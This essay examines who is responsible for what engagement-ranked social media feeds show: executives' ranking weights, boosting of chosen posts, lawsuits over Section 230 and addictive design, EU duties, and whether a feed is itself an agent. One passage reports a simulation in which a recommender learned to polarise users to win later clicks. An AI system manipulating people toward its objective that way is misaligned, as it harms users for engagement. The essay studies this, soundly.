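The developer's share in the act depends on what she knew and what she could have done about it. Suppose she notices that most of the extra viewing comes from teenagers after midnight. If she reports this and an executive launches the model anyway, the executive bears most of the responsibility. If she leaves it out of her report to protect her bonus, the executive never gets to weigh the harm, and the late nights are partly her doing. The possibility that someone else would have built the model weakens the claim that she controlled the outcome, but it doesn't excuse her part in it.

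| Party | Control | Purpose | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who improves a prediction | Partly | Only if she shares the company's goal | No |
| Executive who sets the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for results he could expect |
| Investor with a few shares | No | Partly | No |
| The company as a whole | Yes | Yes | Yes, for results it could expect |

A small investor profits from longer sessions but can't change the feed's ranking weights. A few owners have far more power. The Justice Department's legal opinion *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (July 2026) notes that people generally think of Mark Zuckerberg as Meta's owner because "super-voting" shares let him control the company.

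### Changes to the objective at Facebook

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product teams would change from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 show that the company pursued this goal by assigning points to interactions. A like counted for 1 point, a reshare without added text for 5 and a substantial comment for 30. Staff later warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought comments and reshares. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

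In 2020, according to the *Journal*, employees proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Zuckerberg accepted the change for posts about politics and health. According to an internal account of the meeting, he would not extend the change to other posts if doing so significantly reduced meaningful social interactions.

The announcement is public, and the documents are good evidence of the weights and the warnings. They don't show that Zuckerberg wanted angrier politics in 2018, and the anger may have surprised him. But by 2020 his staff had told him about this side effect and offered a way to reduce it. By letting it continue, he authorised a risk he knew about, even if he would have preferred a calmer feed. So a surprise like this doesn't show that nobody controls the outcome, though some people conclude that it does.

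Even a smaller change, to a single weight, can affect what users see. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. After the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

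Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election are further evidence that executives could change what people saw within days. The *New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Zuckerberg had agreed soon after the vote to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, which made outlets such as CNN and NPR more prominent. Some employees asked to keep the change, but executives replied that it had always been temporary.

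The same report described a test of a model that predicted which posts users would call "bad for the world". Ranking those posts lower meant people saw fewer of them, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company approved a weaker version that left more of the bad posts in place and didn't reduce visits. Executives, rather than the developers who showed that the feed could be improved, decided how many visits to give up for that improvement.

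### Boosting chosen posts

Changing a weight affects every post, but an operator can also pick out particular posts or people. In January 2023 *Forbes* reported that employees of TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could "heat" a video, pushing it into people's For You feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for about 1–2% of daily views. *Forbes* also reported that some employees had misused heating, for example to promote their own accounts or a spouse's.

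TikTok confirmed that it promoted, or "heated", some videos to vary what people saw and introduce new creators. It said these made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, which is compatible with their getting 1–2% of all views. If both figures describe the same period and country, heated videos got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The practice is well documented, but its purpose in particular cases usually isn't. An employee who heats a spouse's account acts through the feed for a private purpose that the company never authorised.

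The evidence about Elon Musk's posts is more disputed. In February 2023 a post by Musk about the Super Bowl drew far fewer views than one by President Joe Biden. The newsletter *Platformer* reported, based on employees' accounts and internal messages, that about 80 Twitter engineers then worked on the problem and changed the system to let his posts bypass filters and to multiply their scores by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than normal exposure and blamed a bug for some of what users had seen.

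The code Twitter published the following month contained a label for posts by Musk, alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only for measurement, and the company soon removed them. The label shows that Twitter tracked how his posts did, not that it boosted them. If *Platformer* was right, Musk meets all three conditions for acting through the feed, and the engineers who wrote the exception share in the act more than most, because they knew whom it was for.

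Outside researchers have also looked for signs of a boost in public engagement data. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) found a sharp change in engagement with Musk's posts around 13 July 2024. Views rose by about 138% and reposts by about 238%, more than for other prominent accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views compared with Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts.

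A change in ranking could explain this, but 13 July was also the day a gunman shot Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. Many people would have wanted to read Musk's posts that week whatever the algorithm did, and none of the comparison accounts belonged to a billionaire who had just entered the campaign. Interest alone is a little less able to explain the pattern for the Republican-leaning accounts, since interested readers usually also like and share more. Even if the ranking did change, the system could have been reacting to a surge of attention. It is also unclear whether anyone ordered the rightward tilt that researchers measured in X's feed in 2023.

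### Who controls TikTok's American algorithm

More than one company may be operating TikTok's American feed. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the app in the United States or face a ban. The law also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship", including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. In January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app.

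Three managing investors, Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, together hold 45% of the venture. ByteDance holds 19.9%, more than any one of the three, but most of the directors are American and, according to the Justice Department, ByteDance doesn't have enough votes to change the board. In its announcement, published by Silver Lake, the venture promises to retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data and to keep it in Oracle's cloud.

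The Justice Department concluded from this that ByteDance neither provides nor develops the American app, so federal employees may use it on government devices. It reasoned that the venture is revising the app's most important software, but it relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for the facts.

In a letter to the venture's president, Senator Edward Markey (2026) objected that ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, which he considers the kind of relationship Congress meant to end. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a copy of the code once or would keep supplying updates, and which company would design, train and fine-tune each model. A Justice Department official had earlier estimated that TikTok's algorithms ran to two billion lines of code and would take three years to review. Markey also raised the possibility that ByteDance could hide a malicious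 change in an urgent security update, which the venture would have to either install quickly to protect users or delay to check properly.

Retraining on American data matters because what a model learns depends heavily on the behaviour in its training data, but it mainly changes the model's predictions. If the venture retrained every model and kept the values ByteDance had chosen for likes, comments and viewing time, ByteDance's judgement about how much each should count would still shape the feed. TikTok's most useful disclosure would therefore be who can change those values.

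Fortune (2026) reported that the arrangement will keep generating meaningful revenue for ByteDance, so both companies have reason to want an engaging feed. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), filed by investors in TikTok's competitors who are suing over the deal, alleges that it lets ByteDance push propaganda at Americans and take their data. According to The Information, the venture's security chief, Will Farrell, is due to answer questions about Chinese influence on the algorithm at a House committee's public round table on 15 December 2026. Reuters relayed that report in *TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine* without confirming it.

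Whoever controls the feed also decides which experiments to run on the people using it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *TikTok's safety experiment* that in August 2026 two senators gave TikTok until 1 September to answer 13 questions about a safety experiment on 15 million American users.

### Whose speech a recommendation is

Two American laws dominate disputes over feeds. The First Amendment protects speech from government interference. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Section 230 stops most lawsuits over users' posts before they reach a jury, but whether it also covers a platform's decision to recommend those posts is disputed.

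In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided terrorism by hosting and recommending the group's posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the algorithms were agnostic about content, since they matched any post with people likely to view it, and that the companies did not intend to help the attackers. It held that providing their ordinary service to everyone did not amount to knowingly and substantially assisting the attack. The ruling concerned a law against aiding terrorism and did not address Section 230.

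*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) dealt with laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms moderate posts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority explained that a platform expresses something of its own when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards. The majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave.

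Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed that kind of feed in a separate opinion. If a company's leaders decide to remove certain views and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She doubted that the same is true of an algorithm that only shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when the owners have an AI model determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* cites her opinion only for the point that algorithms can be protected expression. It omits her doubt about algorithms that predict what users will like, which is the part of her opinion most relevant to engagement ranking.

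Less than two months after the *Moody* ruling, a federal appeals court for the region that includes Pennsylvania used it against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the mother of Nylah Anderson, aged ten, sued after Nylah died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a platform only from claims about information that someone else provided.
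2. Under *Moody*, a platform's selection and arrangement of posts is its own expression.
3. TikTok's algorithm selected the challenge video for Nylah.
4. Therefore, the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 doesn't protect it.

The court added that the answer might have been different if she had searched for the video. The ruling let part of the lawsuit continue but didn't find TikTok liable. The weak point in the court's reasoning is the second step, because *Moody* left open whether a feed built from users' behaviour counts as the platform's expression.

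Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a victim of the 2015 church shooting in Charleston argued that Facebook had radicalised the killer. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* quotes the Fourth Circuit's concession that Facebook directs racist content "to likely receptive users to maximize Facebook's profits". The judges thus accepted that the company had both control and a purpose, but still held that Section 230 barred the claim and that only Congress could change this. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the outcome.

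### Claims about addictive design

Plaintiffs have had more success when they challenge a platform's design rather than the content of its posts. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta. According to Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta*, it was the first state high court to rule this way on a full appellate record. A New Mexico trial court took a similar view of algorithms and engagement features in August.

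A Los Angeles jury ruled on such a claim in March 2026. The plaintiff, then 20, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed recommendation algorithms and autoplay, among other features, for her depression and body dysmorphia. The jury found that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, CNN, 2026). It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Half of the $6 million in damages was punitive, because jurors also found malice, oppression or fraud (*Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

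The percentages divide the damages between two defendants, but they don't measure how much of the harm came from ranking and how much from notifications or autoplay. The jury assigned no share to the engineers, which fits the view that a company acts through its staff.

In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The next Los Angeles trial never reached a verdict because Meta settled as it was starting and Snap, the last defendant, settled at the beginning of November (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).

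In August, Meta reached a much larger settlement with nearly every American state and territory over harm to teenagers, and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) values the settlement at up to $18 billion, while *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts it at $17.1 billion. A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing.

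Courts have been more reluctant to let claims proceed when the person suing isn't the user. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). Two weeks later New York's highest court dismissed claims over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting, in which a white supremacist killed ten Black people.

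Survivors and victims' families argued that addictive platforms had helped to radicalise the killer. The court held, by four votes to three, that they had not adequately alleged that the shooting was a foreseeable result of how Meta, Google, Snap and Reddit designed their platforms. The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* quotes the majority's view that the killer's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The newspaper's summary says the ruling kept the companies' Section 230 immunity, but WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the majority didn't decide whether this group of companies had that immunity. A legal fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had supported the companies, also said that the question remained open.

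Judge Caitlin Halligan wrote separately that users harmed by an addictive design might have a claim, unlike people harmed by what those users later do. John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, objected that the killer could then sue over his own addiction while his victims' families could not. The objection has force, because many American states let someone injured by a drunk driver sue the bar that kept serving the driver. But very few people who use a feed commit murder, so it is harder to foresee than a drunk customer driving home. Judge Jenny Rivera, joined by two other judges in a partial dissent, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice.

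Foreseeability helps determine what a company is responsible for, much as authorisation helps determine who acted. A company that tunes a feed to lengthen sessions can expect some users to lose sleep, so it is fair to ask the company to justify that harm. It would need to have received much more specific warnings before we could say it had accepted a massacre as a consequence.

### European duties

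The EU's Digital Services Act deals mainly with platforms' duties, and less with whose speech a feed is. Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Each year, they must assess whether their systems create serious risks, including to elections, health and children, and reduce any they find. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

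These duties require the operator to examine its own ranking and change it if necessary, even when every user has clicked freely. This is hard to reconcile with Mbioh's complaint that European law treats platforms as mere tools.

Enforcement has started with easier targets than ranking. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. In January 2026 it widened an investigation of X to cover the recommender system, including its switch to Grok-based ranking. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. TikTok can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

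National courts can act as well. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram save Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling. The apps had been switching users back to the profiled feed, and a user's choice does little to authorise what a feed shows if the operator keeps undoing it.

### Claiming the feed and disowning its effects

American platforms often defend their feeds by calling ranking their own protected speech while also saying that Section 230 protects them because the posts come from others. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that Meta used both arguments in August 2026 when it asked the Supreme Court to stop an addiction lawsuit by Nevada. To critics, platforms that argue this way seem to be claiming the feed as their own work without accepting responsibility for it.

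The usual reply is that the two laws address different questions. The editor of a poetry anthology makes a statement by choosing and arranging the poems, though she didn't write them. A law could protect her choice from government censors and also protect her from being sued for libel over one of the poems. Section 230 even seems to imply that online services do some publishing, because forbidding courts to treat them as publishers would have little point if they never acted like publishers.

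The reply shows that the legal positions are consistent, but the editor is still responsible for her selection. If she put a poem with instructions for a deadly stunt into a book for ten-year-olds, she couldn't excuse herself by saying that someone else wrote the poem. *Anderson* uses similar reasoning. The critics' complaint is also stronger when it concerns facts, because a company can't truthfully tell one judge that its ranking expresses its editorial judgement and another that the same ranking only reflects what users like.

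In a recent case, the second description counted against the platforms. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. Meta, Google and TikTok argued that this violated their right to free speech, but Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law on 5 August 2026. According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, Davila compared the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and distinguished them from the companies' community guidelines, which do express moral judgements. *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Field, 2026) reported that a judge refused again on 21 August.

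Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that it makes no sense to protect a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. Platforms can also complain that courts are inconsistent. In *Anderson*, the court treated the feed as TikTok's own speech, so the company lost its immunity. The court in the California case decided that the feed was not the company's speech, so the company lost its constitutional protection. Different courts made these rulings, but a platform could face both at once.

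Someone at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like, and no user's behaviour dictated that number, so a mirror is a poor description of how ranking works. Davila could still be right about the First Amendment, because an operator can act through a feed without saying anything through it. Similarly, a casino's managers decide where to put the slot machines, how bright to make the lights and how often the machines pay out. Nobody would call that arrangement speech, but it serves the managers' purpose, and they can fairly be asked to justify it.

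## Whether the system pursues goals of its own

Facebook's executives chose weights meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions", and political parties responded by posting content that provoked outrage. If neither users nor executives wanted that result, the system may seem to have pursued a goal of its own.

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, argue that a feed can have a goal that none of its users share. They start from the idea of a social machine, a system whose working parts include people, with an interface that structures what those people can do. Auctions, voting schemes and assembly lines are older examples. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

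1. An agent is any system that chooses among actions, when something in its surroundings depends on the choice.
2. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states determine its choices, in a way that depends on its past and present dealings with its surroundings.
3. An autonomous agent is goal-driven if its choices do better than chance at reaching some outcome, which we can then call its goal.
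4. A recommender system and its users together choose which posts to show, base the choice on what users have done, and do better than chance at keeping people engaged.
5. Therefore, the recommender and its users form an autonomous, goal-driven agent, and its goal need not be the goal of anyone taking part.

The users count as parts of this agent because the software would have no data to act on without their clicks. Cristianini and colleagues compare the whole to an ant colony, which finds a good nest site although no ant is in charge.

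Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo use "autonomous" in a weaker sense than usual. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, they count a thermostat as autonomous but not an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions.

### The ESP game

The paper's simplest example is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. The game pairs strangers at random, shows them the same picture, and gives them points when they type the same word. They can't communicate, so their best strategy is to type words that describe the picture. Once a pair has agreed on "dog", later pairs who see that picture must find a different word, such as "leash". The players want points, but the game as a whole produces labels for pictures.

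In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Cristianini and colleagues cite a larger figure, 5,000 people labelling more than 400 million pictures in a month, as an experimental result, but it was a projection based on the average pair's rate of 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 2,500 pairs playing day and night for 31 days would produce about 434 million labels.

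The game shows that a system can work towards something its participants aren't trying to achieve. But its designers, von Ahn and Dabbish, did have that goal, because they built the game to label most of the images on the web. If enough players had agreed to type "a" for every picture, they would have scored well and produced useless labels. The designers planned to watch for a sudden fall in the time pairs took to agree, and then to match players with recordings of earlier games so that the trick stopped working. Nobody would have had a reason to add that defence without people who cared about the labels.

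### Telling goals from side effects

Cristianini and colleagues identify a system's goal with the net effect of its choices. They take this idea from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who said that "the purpose of a system is what it does". On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but that isn't their purpose. Likewise, a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients doesn't aim to cure only two-thirds. The objection also applies to feeds, which regularly drain phone batteries without having that as a goal.

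A better test, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A mouse that turns right to find cheese will turn left once it learns that the cheese is usually on the left, but a rock blocking a pipe will not change if the pipe gets wider.

Suppose a feed shows many insults, which draw replies and also make readers dislike the other party. If insults stopped drawing replies, the retrained model would predict fewer replies to them, and they would rank lower. If they drew as many replies but no longer made anyone hostile, the ranking would stay the same. So the feed is directed at replies, and the hostility is a side effect.

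The answer could be different for a system that plans ahead. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the program recommended posts that polarised people in order to get more clicks later. If those posts had stopped polarising anyone, further training would have led the program to stop recommending them. Polarisation was therefore a means to the program's goal. Researchers have not shown that any real feed works this way.

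The test also affects what counts as part of the agent. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. A trained ranking model is similar, since it adapts to a change in the effects of its choices only if someone trains it further. By this test, the agent behind a feed includes the engineers who retrain the model and the executives who decide which results count as success.

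### Goals that somebody else sets

Cristianini and colleagues accept that designers usually set a system's goal, but say that this need not make it less autonomous. They give the example of American eels, which all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, although each eel chooses its own actions on the way. The comparison works for the choice of means, since no executive picks the next video, but less well for the goal. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions by setting their weight to zero, and nobody can redirect the eels that easily. Chai and Railton point out that agents in nature can form and revise their final goals as well as the steps towards them.

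The paper is inconsistent about where a feed's goals come from. It says that a recommender pursues a goal set from outside, perhaps advertising revenue, but concludes that the goals of such systems emerge from the whole and are not the ones designers intended. By the paper's own account, what emerges is mostly effects such as echo chambers. There is little reason to call these effects goals unless the system would change its choices if they disappeared.

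A system can also do a job without having a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives the example of the heart, which has the function of pumping blood but isn't an agent. Butlin argues that an image classifier trained by supervised learning, which is shown the right answer for each example, also has a function without being an agent. But Butlin does count a system trained by reinforcement learning as an agent, because it learns to take actions that bring no reward now but make a later reward possible.

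By Butlin's standard, X's ranking model has a function but no goal, because it uses supervised learning to predict recorded reactions. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over a whole session would have a goal by that standard, but engineers would still have chosen clicks as the reward.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a much more demanding view, enactivism, which bases agency on the organisation of living things. On this view, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have standards that come from its own need to survive, and actively regulate its dealings with the world. A feed faintly resembles such an agent, because it would lose the clicks it learns from if it bored its users. But whether it keeps running depends on the company that pays for the servers and can switch them off. The feed also has no natural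 boundary that settles whether someone who deleted the app last week is still part of the system.

### A useful description or a real agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This definition seems to make agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the usefulness of such a description as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one.

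List also argues that a mechanical explanation doesn't rule out agency. A voter can vote for a reason even though neurons firing in her brain produce the vote. So even if a feed is only arithmetic, that alone doesn't show that it lacks agency.

The evidence that something is an agent is strongest when we can't explain its behavior without treating it as one. It would be hard to explain why an airline cut its fares without mentioning what it wanted and what it expected its rivals to do. But we can explain why a feed ranked post B above post A by giving the predicted probability of each kind of engagement, the weight each kind received, and the reasons people had for choosing those weights. "The feed wants replies" summarizes this explanation and can help a creator guess which posts will spread, but it doesn't reveal a goal that the explanation left out.

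The argument does show that a feed is an agent, but only in a thin sense that is easy to meet. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that many AI systems immediately meet the basic definition of an agent used by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose standard example is a simple robot.

### Why a company may qualify when its feed does not

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) distinguishes being an agent from being fit to be held responsible. An agent needs states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A thermostat qualifies because it has a temperature reading, a target temperature and a switch. Being fit to be held responsible requires three more things, which a company can have but a feed mostly lacks.

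| Condition | A well-organised company | A feed and its users |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on information in pursuit of a goal | Yes | Yes, in the thin sense |
| Can judge whether its choices are right and act on that judgement | Yes, through its procedures | No |
| Can get the information that judgement needs | Yes | It holds much of the data but can't use them to judge right and wrong |
| Has alternatives and controls its choice | Yes | Only in pursuing the objective it has |

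A group such as a company can make a judgement of its own. List illustrates this with a court of three judges who must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. The person is liable only if he did what he is accused of, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points, so all three think he isn't liable. But two of the three judges accept each point, so if the court votes point by point, it finds him liable. That verdict follows from the court's procedure and matches no judge's own opinion.

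A feed's users also produce a result that none of them chose, but they have no procedure for considering reasons together. A critic can ask a company's board to reconsider, but no body exists that could receive such a request on behalf of the feed and its users.

Engineers can build something like a moral judgement into a ranking, as Facebook's engineers did with their "bad for the world" model. But users supplied the opinions behind that model, and executives decided how much those opinions should count. List sees no reason in principle why a future machine couldn't make such judgements itself and act on them.

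Not everyone accepts that companies are agents either. Fourie cites the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that we can only speak "as if" it had intentions. If Velasquez is right, the people in the company are responsible rather than the company itself, but that gives us no reason to assign responsibility to the feed.

### The responsibility gap

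If a feed can't be responsible for what it does, perhaps nobody is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits Andreas Matthias with coining the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases of this kind. The argument is roughly:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Some machines that learn behave in ways their makers can neither foresee nor control.
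3. Therefore, their makers are not responsible for that behaviour, and there may be nobody else who is.

Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept the gap. Cristianini and colleagues similarly ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to keep fake news from circulating on a system it can't steer.

The second step is only partly true of feeds. A company can foresee that rewarding replies may spread insults, even though nobody can predict which ones. Its executives can also change the ranking, as Facebook's did after the 2020 election. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes harder cases, such as an AI agent that keeps operating after its owner dies or whose controller hides behind anonymous shell companies, but the operator of a large feed is easy to find.

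Responsibility gaps also existed before learning machines. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would close this gap by holding the company itself responsible. He adds that before getting a licence, a powerful organisation could be required to show that it has procedures for recognising and acting on its responsibilities.

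List also warns against assuming that every harm has a responsible party. If people are hurt in a freak crowd crush in a town centre and everyone behaved properly, it would be a mistake to invent a culprit.

Philosophers disagree about how much these responsibility gaps matter. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), fatalists think nothing can close them, while deflationists think existing institutions can handle them. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, including how much weight to give to reactions such as blame and resentment. Someone may owe compensation or have a duty to fix a problem even if nobody deserves blame.

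### Hostility that nobody intended

Suppose a platform gives replies more weight in its ranking because its executives want more conversation. Over the next year, users see more insults and grow colder towards the opposing political party. Nobody wanted this hostility; the users who replied were trying to win arguments, and the engineers were trying to make accurate predictions.

One reply to the supposed gap is that the company had a duty to look for this effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that legal responsibility for a machine's failures depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. Just as a supermarket can check its floor even though it can't predict which customer will slip, a platform can regularly compare the share of hostile posts in its ranked feed with the share in a chronological one. Perhaps it could do this as part of the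 yearly risk assessment that EU law requires of the largest platforms.

A duty to monitor also stops a company from escaping responsibility by choosing not to find out about harms. It works less well for harms that develop slowly or affect many people at once, because experiments can miss them.

Liability without fault goes further. In many countries, a firm that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. A platform could likewise have to pay for harm from its ranking, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The wall's owner can be paid the cost of the repair, but if a feed makes ten million people one degree colder towards their opponents, it is hard to say who should receive the money or how much.

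A tax on amplified hostility would not require anyone to identify victims, but it would give platforms a reason to bury justified anger, such as tenants' posts about a landlord who stole their deposits. Neither a tax nor liability without fault would establish that anyone had done wrong, which is what some victims most want.

The most convincing reply is that once the company's researchers report that the reply weight is spreading insults, keeping the weight is a choice, and the hostility that follows is not an accident. The executives may have a good defence, for instance that every available fix would also hide important news, but they have to give it.

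A platform can knowingly accept hostility as a side effect without having hostility as its purpose. Similarly, a bus company that accepts exhaust fumes doesn't have pollution as its purpose, since it would gladly switch to clean buses at the same price. One reader in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* therefore goes too far in suggesting that side effects become part of a system's purpose when people take them into account and go ahead anyway.

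A company reveals more about its priorities when it refuses a fix that has few drawbacks. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the most popular reading of Beer's slogan: if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it unchanged, they may care more about another purpose it achieves. If a company says it wants civil conversation but rejects a change that would reduce insults but also slightly reduce visits, it probably cares more about the visits.

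The company can be held responsible without excusing the people inside it. List distinguishes those who carry out a group's decisions, those who authorise them and those who design the organisation. An engineer who maintains the ranking, a director who approves it and a founder who set up the company so that nobody could overrule him may each bear some responsibility, though their combined share need not equal the company's.

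Any gap in responsibility for amplified hostility is mainly in the period before the company could reasonably have discovered the effect. A company's defence that it could not have known was more plausible for the first engagement-ranked feeds than it is now. Newspapers reported Facebook's internal warnings in 2021, and researchers have since measured how hostile posts affect readers. An operator who launches a similar feed today may still be unable to predict how much hostility it will cause, but has good reason to check.
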